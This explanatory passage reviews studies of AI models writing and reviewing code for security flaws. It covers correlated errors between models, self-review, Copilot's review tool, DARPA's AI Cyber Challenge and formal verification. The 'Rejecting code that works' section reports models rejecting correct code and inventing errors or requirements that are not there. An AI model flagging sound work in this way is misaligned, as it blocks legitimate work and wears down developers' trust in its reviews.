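About 70% of the shared error in the models' answers would have occurred even if the models had been independent. The probes shared fewer errors because they were more accurate, not because their mistakes were more varied. The ratio of actual shared error to the amount expected under independence is about 1.4 for the answers and 1.7 for the probes. Choosing the method with the lower ratio would therefore let more false claims through.

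Pairing models from different families had little effect on the share of false claims that both models accepted. With one type of probe, the share fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, even though the correlation between the models' errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26. With another type, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

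### From quiz questions to code review

The arithmetic is the same for quizzes and code review. Two models that agree may both be wrong, and an accurate second model can be more useful than an unusual one. The percentages from quizzes don't carry over to code review, because the tasks differ too much. Two models taking a quiz answer the same question, whereas in code review one model writes a login page and the other looks for what is wrong with it. Two models could therefore write the same insecure query and still both flag it in review. However, Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output than when both judge a fixed claim.

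A program can also go wrong in many more ways than a quiz answer chosen from a short list. A code reviewer can run tests or look up a library's current version, which may expose a mistake that both models would make from memory. Looking up the version would help with the outdated `requests` release that models from competing companies all tend to choose.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) gives more direct evidence. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed their own and each other's draft programs, and the researchers counted how many failing drafts each review fixed and how many working drafts it broke.

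| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own failing drafts, so it could catch at least some of its own mistakes. Claude's review of GPT-5.5's drafts raised the share of working programs by 18.1 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for GPT-5.5's own review. But when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, the share of working programs fell. Claude was the stronger writer, and a reviewer from another company helped only when it was also the better model. The experiment measured only whether programs worked, so leaving a working but insecure query in place would not have counted against the reviewer.

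Static analysers avoid the problem of shared training data because they apply fixed rules. Ghanem considers them independent of the writing model for the flaws they cover, and sees their limited coverage as the main weakness. But this independence can disappear if developers use the same analyser to train the writing model, as Improta and colleagues did with Semgrep.

Suppose a model's programs contain 100 flaws and an analyser detects half of them. If training with that analyser removes exactly those 50, the analyser will miss all the flaws that remain, although it still catches half of the flaws in other people's code. The coincident-failure ratio doubles from 1 to 2, but the number of undetected flaws stays at 50.

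## Models asked to review their own vulnerable code

Blain and Noiseux (2026) asked language models to review their own flawed programs for security, and the models recognised 70 of 89 as vulnerable. In the same paper, *Broken by Default*, seven models first wrote code for 500 programming requests, and a program called a solver then searched for inputs that would trigger the flaws.

### A multiplication that wraps around

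The requests covered memory allocation, integer arithmetic, authentication, cryptography and user input, with 100 for each. One asked for a C function that reads *n* integers and returns them as an array. All seven models produced versions of this line:

```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

The function `malloc` reserves memory. An integer usually takes four bytes, so the line requests 4*n* bytes. In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest possible number is 2³² − 1, and larger results wrap around, starting again from zero. If *n* is 2³⁰ + 1, the true product is 2³² + 4, which wraps around to 4. The program reserves room for one integer and then writes more than a billion, overwriting other data in memory. A safe version first checks that *n* is small enough.

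Blain and Noiseux's detector, COBALT, looks for risky patterns like this one. For some of them, it also writes the condition for failure as a formula and passes it to Z3, a solver that either finds values that make a formula true or proves none exist. Here the formula is 4*n* < *n*, which can only be true if the product wraps around. One solution is *n* = 2³⁰ + 1.

COBALT found flaws in 55.8% of the 3,500 programs. The rate varied by model, from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o, and by category, from 25% for cryptography to 87% for integer arithmetic. The solver confirmed 1,055 flaws, and the other findings were pattern matches.

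A solution to the formula doesn't prove that an attacker can exploit the program, because the solver can choose any value of *n* and other code may limit it. On a 64-bit machine, C normally does this multiplication with 64-bit numbers, so the program requests 4.3 gigabytes when *n* is 2³⁰ + 1, and the product doesn't wrap around. It would wrap around only if *n* were at least 2⁶², which an ordinary 32-bit integer can't hold.

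The researchers also attacked seven selected programs and succeeded with six, so some of the flaws are real, but seven examples can't confirm the overall rate. Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI, the company that makes the detector, and benefit if other methods look inadequate. They have published their programs and results, so others can check them.

### Security instructions and static analysers

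The researchers ran three further experiments using an earlier set of 50 requests and five models. COBALT flagged 162 of the resulting 250 programs (64.8%). When the researchers told the models to follow good security practice and guard against integer overflow, it flagged 152 (60.8%). Mistral Large improved most, writing six fewer flawed programs, while Llama 3.3 wrote one more. The rate for memory allocation hardly changed, even though the researchers had named the problem in the instruction.

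Security reminders worked better for the chatbots asked to secure a file server. Blain and Noiseux suggest that models learned to leave out the overflow check because most public C code lacks it. They did not test this explanation.

Six static analysers missed 88 of the 90 flaws that the solver confirmed in this set. CodeQL found none. Semgrep flagged the two programs with the remaining flaws, but only because they also used a different risky function. The paper's abstract reports that the six tools together flagged 7.6% of the programs, but that figure covers only Semgrep and Bandit.

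The comparison favours COBALT because it counted only flaws that COBALT itself had found. CodeQL reports this kind of overflow mainly when it can trace the number to an untrusted source, and a short function that receives *n* from elsewhere doesn't show that source. Warning about every such multiplication would produce many false alarms. Blain and Noiseux blame the misses on the difficulty of detecting integer overflow, but 22 of the 90 programs were in Python, whose ordinary integers don't overflow.

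### What 70 out of 89 can show

For the review, each model received its own programs with confirmed flaws. One program dropped out because a request timed out.

| Model | Own flawed programs recognised |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 17 of 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 of 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 of 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 of 19 |
| GPT-4o | 12 of 18 |

Blain and Noiseux conclude that models contain knowledge of these flaws but don't apply it when generating code. They contrast the 78.7% of flawed programs that models recognised in review with the 55.8% of all generated programs that were flawed. But these rates have different denominators and come from different sets of requests, and only four models took part in both.

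The review request also mentioned security, which the original writing requests did not. The experiment with security instructions partly addresses this difference. Models told to guard against overflow still left out the check, yet they usually recognised programs with confirmed flaws when asked to review them. This result supports the researchers' conclusion better than the gap between the two percentages does.

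The bigger problem is that the test set contained only vulnerable programs. A model that called every program vulnerable would match Mistral Large's perfect score, and GPT-4o-mini called almost every program vulnerable in the tests of cryptographic misuse. The study also reports no separate check that each review named the confirmed flaw, so a model could have objected to something else, such as a missing test for whether `malloc` succeeded.

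In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) had Claude Code review nine scripts written by ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini. They asked for at most five flaws per script, and Claude Code reported five for every script, 45 in total. Nine of the 17 types of flaw appeared in code from all three chatbots. The chatbots may share insecure patterns, but because Claude Code always reported the maximum, it could also have been repeating general warnings.

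The models in Blain and Noiseux's test missed 21.3% of the flaws in their own code. We would need their miss rate on similar flaws in code they didn't write to tell whether they are especially bad at finding their own. The coincident-failure ratio would be about 4 if that rate were 5%, but about 0.5 if it were 40%, which would mean the models were better at finding their own flaws. With 356 more reviews, each of the five models could also have checked the other four's programs.

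Even that comparison would reveal only blind spots particular to one model. If all five models had learned from public C code to accept the same unguarded line, they would miss it just as often in each other's programs, and the ratio would be close to 1. Models tend to make the same kinds of mistakes. When *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) listed each model's ten most frequent flaws on one benchmark, the lists together contained only 11 types. A good comparison would therefore also need flaws that are rare in public code.

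### The same reviewers on Codex's code

In *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?*, Mou, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 20 older models judge 531 programs that Codex had written for the first Copilot study. Each model also completed 324 programs itself and then judged those. The table gives counts for the four commercial models, calculated from the published percentages.

| Reviewer | Codex's flaws missed | Codex's sound programs flagged | Own flaws missed | Own sound programs flagged |
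|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 of 477 | 52 of 54 | 20 of 88 | 87 of 236 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 477 | 48 of 54 | 15 of 81 | 65 of 243 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 26 of 477 | 48 of 54 | 33 of 84 | 55 of 240 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86 of 477 | 39 of 54 | 47 of 121 | 59 of 203 |

The counts for the models' own code differ from what the paper appears to report. Mou and colleagues label one column "recall", which normally means the share of flaws found, but its percentages give whole numbers of programs only if they are the share of sound programs that the model judged sound. Mou and colleagues praise InternLM2, a small open model, for finding 92% of its own flaws, but by this calculation it found 25 of 89.

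GPT-4o distinguished flawed programs from sound ones much better in its own code than in Codex's, even though it missed more of its own flaws. It flagged 77% of its own flawed programs and 37% of its sound ones. With Codex's code, it missed only 0.4% of the flawed programs but also flagged nearly all of the sound ones. Its miss rate was about 54 times as high on its own code, at 23%, because it flagged fewer programs there, so the ratio alone is not evidence of a huge blind spot.

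The two sets were also labeled in different ways. Pearce and colleagues had judged Codex's programs with CodeQL and by hand. For the newer programs, Mou and colleagues used a small model they had trained, which agreed with human experts on 74% to 78% of the programs in three samples. Some apparent false alarms may also be real flaws, because both sets of labels covered only the weakness that each task was meant to test. The study therefore can't provide a reliable ratio.

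### Do models go easy on their own code?

GPT-4o approved about half of its own programs but fewer than 1% of Codex's. It might favour its own work, or its code might look better. Tests of correctness and general quality provide some evidence about which explanation is right, although they don't measure security.

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight older models judge whether functions written by those same models and by human programmers worked. They checked the judgments against automatic tests. Only GPT-4 Turbo was measurably more generous to its own code, and the researchers classed the difference as negligible. It was also a poor judge in general, approving half of the Java functions that failed the tests.

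All eight models underrated human-written code. This was partly inevitable, because every human-written function in the study had passed its tests and so could not be overrated. But GPT-4 Turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions, compared with 28% of all working Java functions, so it evidently accepted correct code more readily when a model had written it.

*Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) asked five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whether they had written a given program. Each model's score was the average of its accuracy on its own programs and its accuracy on other models' programs, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 49% and 58%. GPT-5 never claimed to have written any of the programs.

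When they had to pick their own program from a pair, most of the models tended to choose the longer one. GPT-5 picked correctly 82% of the time when the other program was Grok 4 Fast's, but always choosing the longer program would have been right 97.5% of the time. After the researchers removed comments and type labels and replaced the variable names with generic ones, GPT-5's score fell to 45%.

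Barkhordar and Thapa also asked models which of two programs was better, without saying which model had written each. Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred its own code to DeepSeek-V3's in 75% of the pairs, while DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred Claude's in 64% and 63%. Claude's extra preference for its own code disappeared when the researchers standardised the style of the programs. Claude generally preferred documented programs, and its own were usually documented. Most of the models were small or fast versions, and their programs averaged only 7 to 20 lines.

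Comments can mislead a reviewer about whether code works. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) added the comment "correct code" to faulty Python programs. The share that GPT-4o recognised as faulty fell from 63% to 51%, and the share for Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 81% to 65%. A model that labels its own database query "safe" might similarly mislead a security reviewer, though the researchers did not test this.

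These results make it unlikely that models miss flaws because they deliberately favour their own code. They don't rule out gaps in knowledge that affect both writing and reviewing, since a model that has never learned about a flaw will miss it in anyone's code.

### Rejecting code that works

Models can also be too strict as reviewers and reject correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a correct and a faulty solution to each of more than 700 problems and asked whether each solution met the problem description. They first asked for only a yes or no, then also for an explanation, and finally for a repair as well. The table shows the share of correct solutions that three of the models rejected on the 164 problems OpenAI used to test Codex.

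| Request | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 26.2% | 26.2% | 25.6% |
| With an explanation | 58.5% | 34.1% | 23.2% |
| With an explanation and a repair | 73.2% | 36.0% | 34.1% |

GPT-4o accepted 2.4% of the faulty solutions when it answered only yes or no, and none with the longer requests. On a larger set of problems, asking for both an explanation and a repair cut its wrong approvals from 19 to almost none but raised its wrong rejections from 184 to 451. The models claimed a logic error that wasn't there in almost half of the explained rejections of correct code, and invented a requirement in another 14%. Some of those objections may have been reasonable where the problem description was vague.

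False alarms can outnumber real finds when most of the code is sound. Suppose 20 of 100 programs are flawed and a reviewer finds 79% of the flaws, as in Blain and Noiseux's test. With a false alarm rate of 26%, it would flag about 16 flawed programs and 21 sound ones. At 73%, it would flag 58 sound ones, and a programmer might soon stop reading the reports. Commercial review tools also have to balance catching flaws against raising false alarms.

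### Using a different model for the second review

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared same-model and cross-model review. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. New sessions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed them.

In the main comparison, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. This doesn't prove that using two different models helped, because GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. On the 29 items where a full comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance.

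Given only the code, Claude did about as well as GPT-5.4, which had also seen the original request. Claude found 37% of the planted errors per review, compared with GPT-5.4's 40%, but 47% of Claude's reports matched a planted error, compared with 36% of GPT-5.4's.

The evidence has other weaknesses. Claude found 56, 37 and 29 errors in its three rounds of reviews, and the main comparison included the best round. The material was in Korean, but many of Claude's reviews in that round were in English, so the automatic matching may have missed some of its correct reports. Song also couldn't check the records of Claude's reviews against the model's original output. A more fundamental problem is that Claude planted the errors on request, so the experiment can't show whether it overlooks mistakes it makes unknowingly. Few of the errors concerned security, and no published comparison settles the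 question for security flaws.

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, the models reviewed mistakes they had actually made, but the researchers measured only whether the programs worked. The instructions required every reviewer to return a complete program without first deciding whether the draft needed changing, which helps explain why GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's working drafts. In one case, it replaced a correct method for finding medians with a faulty one. The researchers suggest asking reviewers to decide whether a draft needs changing before they write any code.

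### Repeated corrections that add flaws

The risk grows when a model keeps revising its own work. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten C and Java programs that had passed security checks. They had GPT-4o revise each program ten times with no human correction in between. In separate runs, they asked for faster code, new features, better security or general improvement.

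| Goal of the revisions | New flaws across the ten programs | Critical flaws |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 | 29 |
| Speed | 124 | 37 |
| General improvement | 67 | 14 |
| Security | 38 | 7 |

Asking for security added the fewest flaws, but still nearly four per program over the ten rounds. The researchers also report that critical flaws rose by 37.6% after five rounds. The baseline for that percentage is unclear, because the original programs had no known flaws.

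Adding features creates more opportunities for mistakes, but the security requests to GPT-4o included an instruction to keep the existing functions. Each round also included a request for improvements, even if the program needed none. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) describes a similar problem in 96 series of revisions by GPT-4o, in which the model sometimes removed code that checked input. Security got worse in 28.6% of cases, even with explicit instructions to strengthen protection.

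Shukla and colleagues found that when they asked GPT-4o to make sound programs more secure, it often replaced standard cryptographic functions with its own versions or added deprecated ciphers. Cryptographic errors made up about a fifth of the flaws in these security-focused runs, a larger share than in runs with any other goal.

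## AI review tools tested on known vulnerabilities

A review tool on GitHub usually receives a proposed change and comments on whatever seems to need attention, without being asked whether the program is secure. In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) tested how well such a tool finds known security flaws. They used Copilot's automatic review feature, which was in public preview in February 2025. They put the flawed code from each of seven deliberately vulnerable projects into a pull request and let Copilot review it without further instructions.

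| Project | Files reviewed | Comments | Subject of the comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allsafe, a mobile app | 117 of 123 | 4 | Possible crashes and other errors |
| WebGoat, a web application | 1,011 of 1,019 | 1 | Spelling |
| Cross-site scripting example | 6 of 9 | 0 | – |
| SQL injection example | 4 of 9 | 2 | Spelling |
| Wireshark, a network analyser | 878 of 898 | 0 | – |
| Insecure cookie example | 7 of 11 | 2 | Spelling |
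| dvws-node, a web service | 46 of 50 | 0 | – |

Copilot made nine comments on 2,069 files, and none identified a known vulnerability. Even with repeat reviews, the total stayed below 20 comments. The three small examples come from SARD, a US government collection of programs with labelled flaws, and should have been the easiest to judge.

In a second review of dvws-node, Copilot made seven comments, some about password fields and sanitizing user input. Amro and Alalfi take this as a sign that Copilot's output varies from one run to the next. However, they also made small changes to the code and added the instruction "review code" for the repeat reviews, so chance isn't the only possible cause.

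The study includes no repaired versions of the projects, so it gives no false alarm rate. The researchers also planned to run CodeQL on the same code for comparison but report no results, so it is unclear how many of these flaws a rule-based analyser would have caught.

### Why Copilot made so few comments

The size of the changes explains at most part of the result. Most human reviewers couldn't properly review a pull request with almost 900 Wireshark files. Copilot's reviewer later had a limit of 300 files or 20,000 lines, which GitHub removed in August 2026. The Wireshark and WebGoat requests were at least about three times that size. Copilot listed most of their files as reviewed, but that doesn't show how closely it had examined them. Size can't explain the results for the three SARD examples, which have no more than 11 files each.

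Copilot may also have missed vulnerabilities because it lacked context. Amro and Alalfi argue that it couldn't follow a visitor's input from one function or file to the next, which is often necessary to recognise an injection. This explanation is less convincing for the insecure cookie, where the program leaves out one setting. However, Copilot skipped at least a third of the files in each SARD example, and it couldn't have found a flaw in a file it skipped.

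GitHub may also have tuned Copilot to comment rarely, in which case it might have withheld warnings it rated as uncertain. GitHub now describes silence as better than noise, but says its original goal in 2024 was thoroughness and the preference for fewer, more useful comments came later. Copilot's spelling corrections also fit poorly with a high threshold, since a tool that suppresses unimportant remarks should drop those first.

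The result could also come from weaknesses shared by the models that write code and those that review it. Copilot missed SQL injection and cross-site scripting, both common in public code. But models of about the same age identified most of their own vulnerable programs when researchers asked about security, so they didn't simply lack information about such flaws.

Copilot's review feature skipped Allsafe's `AndroidManifest.xml` because it didn't support that file type, so no model analyzed the file during the review. The file sets the Android app's permissions and determines which parts of it other apps can reach. When Amro and Alalfi asked Copilot's chat feature to review the file, it found vulnerabilities. This was only one file, however, and the result doesn't show whether the chat's model would have found the flaws in files that the review feature did read.

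Models may also have learned to imitate ordinary code reviews. In studies that Monperrus cites, human reviewers mostly commented on style, minor improvements and the purpose of a change, and one study at Microsoft concluded that code reviews "do not find bugs". A model trained on such reviews might correct spelling when asked for a review, but warn about injection when asked about security. The training corpus would then explain the missing warning, even if the model could recognize the code as unsafe. Running the review feature again with a request for security problems would have tested this idea.

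### Older benchmarks and their inflated scores

Before these review tools appeared, researchers mostly tested models on single functions, and the results often looked impressive. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) traced much of the apparent success to poor test data. In BigVul, a popular collection, every function changed by a security fix was labelled vulnerable, but in a manual check only a quarter of the sampled functions were. In another collection, 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions also appeared in the training data. Ding and colleagues built a cleaner collection, PrimeVul, with 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 sound ones. A version of StarCoder2 trained on BigVul had an F-score of 68% on BigVul's test but 3% on PrimeVul's, and training it on PrimeVul raised its PrimeVul score only to 18%. GPT-4 judged pairs consisting of a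 vulnerable function and its repaired version. It got both right in 12.9% of the pairs, compared with 22.7% for random guessing, mainly because it called both versions vulnerable more than half the time. Some of these tasks may have been impossible, since a single function often doesn't show whether other code has already checked the input.

Names, comments and other text that doesn't affect how a program runs can also sway a reviewing model. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023) tested eight models on 228 pieces of code. With the best prompts, GPT-4 judged 43 of 48 short, specially written programs correctly. But renaming functions and variables or adding library functions, without changing the code's security, led to wrong answers in 17% of cases for GPT-4 and 26% for Google's PaLM 2. Sometimes extra blank space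 was enough to cause an error. GPT-4 also reported SQL injection in a correctly parameterised query because one function built the query and another sent it to the database. All the models made mistakes on code from real projects, often by flagging repaired versions as vulnerable. The models in both studies are now old, but the tests showed why a benchmark needs repaired versions alongside the flawed ones.

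### Changes to review products

GitHub has since changed several features that might explain Copilot's poor result in the preview, including its limited context and its handling of large pull requests. GitHub (2025) gave the reviewer tools for exploring the rest of a project and announced that it would add CodeQL checks. GitHub's *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (2026) describes a further redesign in March 2026. The reviewer can now plan how to work through a long change, keep track of its earlier findings and use linked discussions to check what the code is supposed to do.

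According to GitHub's *Code scanning shows AI security detections on pull requests* (2026), a separate feature now also extends coverage by using AI to look for security problems in languages and frameworks that CodeQL doesn't support. This could help with the kinds of files that the preview skipped, but the model works there without CodeQL's rules, and there are no CodeQL results to compare with its own.

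In November 2026, GitHub rebuilt the reviewer again to combine several independent AI reviewers, with the stated aim of finding more bugs with fewer false alarms, according to Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026). Combining them will help less if they miss the same flaws, which they may do if their models learned from similar code.

None of this shows how many known vulnerabilities the current product would miss. In its account of 60 million reviews, GitHub reports that the redesigned system received 8.1% more positive feedback and that reviews now average about 5.1 comments. GitHub judges the tool in use by how developers rate its comments and whether they fix the reported problems before merging. Neither measure counts vulnerabilities the tool missed, because those have no comments. GitHub also tests the tool internally on known problems, but the account gives no miss rate for security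 flaws.

DryRun Security, whose agent found vulnerabilities in 87% of the pull requests in the company's own experiment, also tested its tool on planted flaws. The tool found 88% of them across four types of application, according to Help Net Security. DryRun reports that its tool had the largest advantage over others on logic flaws, such as a login check that the program never applies. DryRun sells the tool it tested, and the 88% figure doesn't account for false alarms. A fair comparison would run DryRun's tool and the current Copilot on the same vulnerable and repaired projects.

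### The AI Cyber Challenge

Systems that combine language models with other security tools have done much better than Copilot's preview. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested seven of them in August 2025, in the final of its two-year AI Cyber Challenge. The systems had to find and repair vulnerabilities in real software without human help. Together they found 54 of 63 planted flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 vulnerabilities that the organisers hadn't planted. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and repaired 25%.

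The systems repaired 43 of the 63 planted flaws, which matches the final repair rate of 68% in the announcement. At one point the announcement incorrectly describes this rate as a share of the flaws found. The systems found 54 flaws, so the repair rate for those was 80%.

To get credit for finding a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program fail, for example by crashing it. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined the systems' code and the competition records to see how the systems produced these inputs. Several of the researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team. In a typical system, a language model and static analysers first listed suspicious places in the code. An agent then wrote a script to produce an input for one of these places, ran the program on it and used the result to improve the next attempt. Systems often passed inputs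 that nearly worked to a fuzzer, an older type of tool that runs a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs until one makes it fail.

Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers alone, without a language model, under laboratory conditions. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only four of the 23 in Java. The finalists found 22 flaws that these fuzzers missed, and the researchers attribute most of this advantage to language models.

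One of the 22 vulnerabilities was a path traversal in Commons Compress, a Java library for handling archives. An attacker could hide the dangerous part of a path with URL encoding, which replaces characters with codes. A fuzzer that changes characters at random is unlikely to produce a working encoded path, but a model can read the decoding step and construct one.

Of the 22 flaws, 15 were in tasks that resembled reviewing a pull request. The system received a recent change to a project and had to find the flaw that the change introduced. The changes with planted flaws were 163 to 1,407 lines long, far smaller than the Wireshark request in the Copilot test. Knowing where to look evidently helped the models a lot.

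The contest also included Wireshark, with 12 planted flaws. The organisers made most of them easy to find with ordinary fuzzing because they wanted to test repairs, so success on those flaws doesn't show that models had overcome whatever limited Copilot's reviewer. Wireshark's size also caused trouble again, as its compiled files took up about a terabyte and probably disrupted the systems of the teams that finished second and third.

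Seven systems together found the 54 flaws, and each had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models, so a routine review with one tool would probably find fewer. But models have improved since August 2025, and a current system might find more.

One part of the contest did test whether teams could judge a specific report. The organisers sent out 13 security alerts formatted like static analyser output, eight genuine and five false. The best-scoring team, 42-b3yond-6ug, mostly relied on a model to classify the alerts and looked for a matching crash only when the model's answer was uncertain. It earned 9.7 points, with at most one point per alert, so it must have judged at least ten correctly. Accepting every alert would have given eight correct answers. A model's judgment can be useful when something else has identified the place to check, although 13 alerts are too few for a reliable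 error rate.

### Reading code, running it and proving it correct

An agent that runs the program can gather evidence of a suspected vulnerability, which a model that only reads the change cannot do. It could submit a hostile username to test for SQL injection, request a file outside a server's public folder, or encrypt two identical blocks to see whether the program uses ECB mode. Such evidence removes many of the false alarms that make models' security reviews hard to use.

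Running the code helps only if the agent has a way to recognise the flaw. In the AI Cyber Challenge, monitoring tools detected memory errors and other failures automatically. But a program that stores passwords with MD5 still works normally, so the agent has to identify MD5 as unsuitable without that help. If both the writing model and the reviewing agent accept MD5, running the program won't expose the mistake, but a static analyser with a rule against MD5 could. A dependency scanner can likewise identify a vulnerable library release that both models miss.

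A badly designed test can also falsely reassure an agent, as it did the people who tested the old file server through a browser and concluded that it was safe.

Running the code can also miss faulty repairs. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to an August 2025 version of Claude Code, along with inputs that triggered them. It produced 53 patches that compiled, stopped the known attack and passed the project's tests. Security experts read the patches and rejected 20. Some prevented the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. One patch for a path traversal flaw, for example, rewrote links in an archive when it should only have checked them. The more accurate competition systems had error rates of about 16% to 21%, but reviewers still found mistakes that the automatic checks had missed.

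GitHub now has an agent that checks its own repairs in a more limited way. According to GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026), the agent changes the code and repeats the analysis that raised the alert before it opens a pull request. This confirms that the analyser no longer reports the problem, but the code could still contain a new flaw or a form of the old one that the analyser can't detect.

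Formal verification goes further than testing because a proof can cover every possible input. A developer writes the required property in mathematical language, for example that a server never opens a file outside its public folder. A person or a model then writes a proof that the code has this property, and a separate program checks each step. The model that writes the proof may have the same habits as the one that wrote the code, but the checker still rejects any invalid step.

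However, a proof is only as useful as the property it proves. If the developer requires the final file path to start with `/home/myapp/static`, a proof could correctly establish this for every request while the server still serves files from the neighbouring folder `/home/myapp/static-private`. The current example on Mozilla's documentation site has this weakness. The proof checker will never catch the error, but a model that reviews the code against the developer's actual aim might.

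Ghanem argues that checking code against a specification cannot catch errors in the specification itself, and that people still have to decide what the specification should require.

### Flaws that are common in public code

None of these tests separates flaws that are common in public code from rare ones, so none can show directly whether a tool overlooks a pattern because it is familiar. Amro and Alalfi used projects that mix many types of flaw. PrimeVul covers 140 types, but its reported scores don't separate frequent patterns from unusual ones. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge wrote most of their flaws by hand so that models couldn't have seen them in training, although many belonged to familiar types, such as buffer overflows and path traversal. This is a good test of whether a system can find a new vulnerability, but not of whether it would accept an insecure line that appears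 in thousands of repositories.

In the most relevant test, Ullah and colleagues changed their programs by adding calls to `strcat` and `strncat`, two C functions that join text. Programmers often recommend `strncat` as safer because it limits how much text it copies, but it can still cause an overflow if the limit is wrong. The models flagged safe uses of `strcat` and passed unsafe uses of `strncat`. They seem to have relied on each function's reputation instead of checking how the program used it, much as people had trusted `path.join` in the file server.

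A direct test would compare two programs with the same type of flaw, one written in a very common form and the other in a rare one. The programs would have to be equally difficult to analyse, and each would need a repaired version. If reviewers missed the common form more often, that would support the idea of a shared blind spot.

The test would also have to account for how often public text warns about each pattern. Suppose a review tool without access to current documentation caught string-joined SQL queries, was inconsistent on the old file server and missed functions deprecated after its knowledge cutoff. All three can be common in public code, so the frequency of warnings in its training data would probably explain its results better than the frequency of the code.
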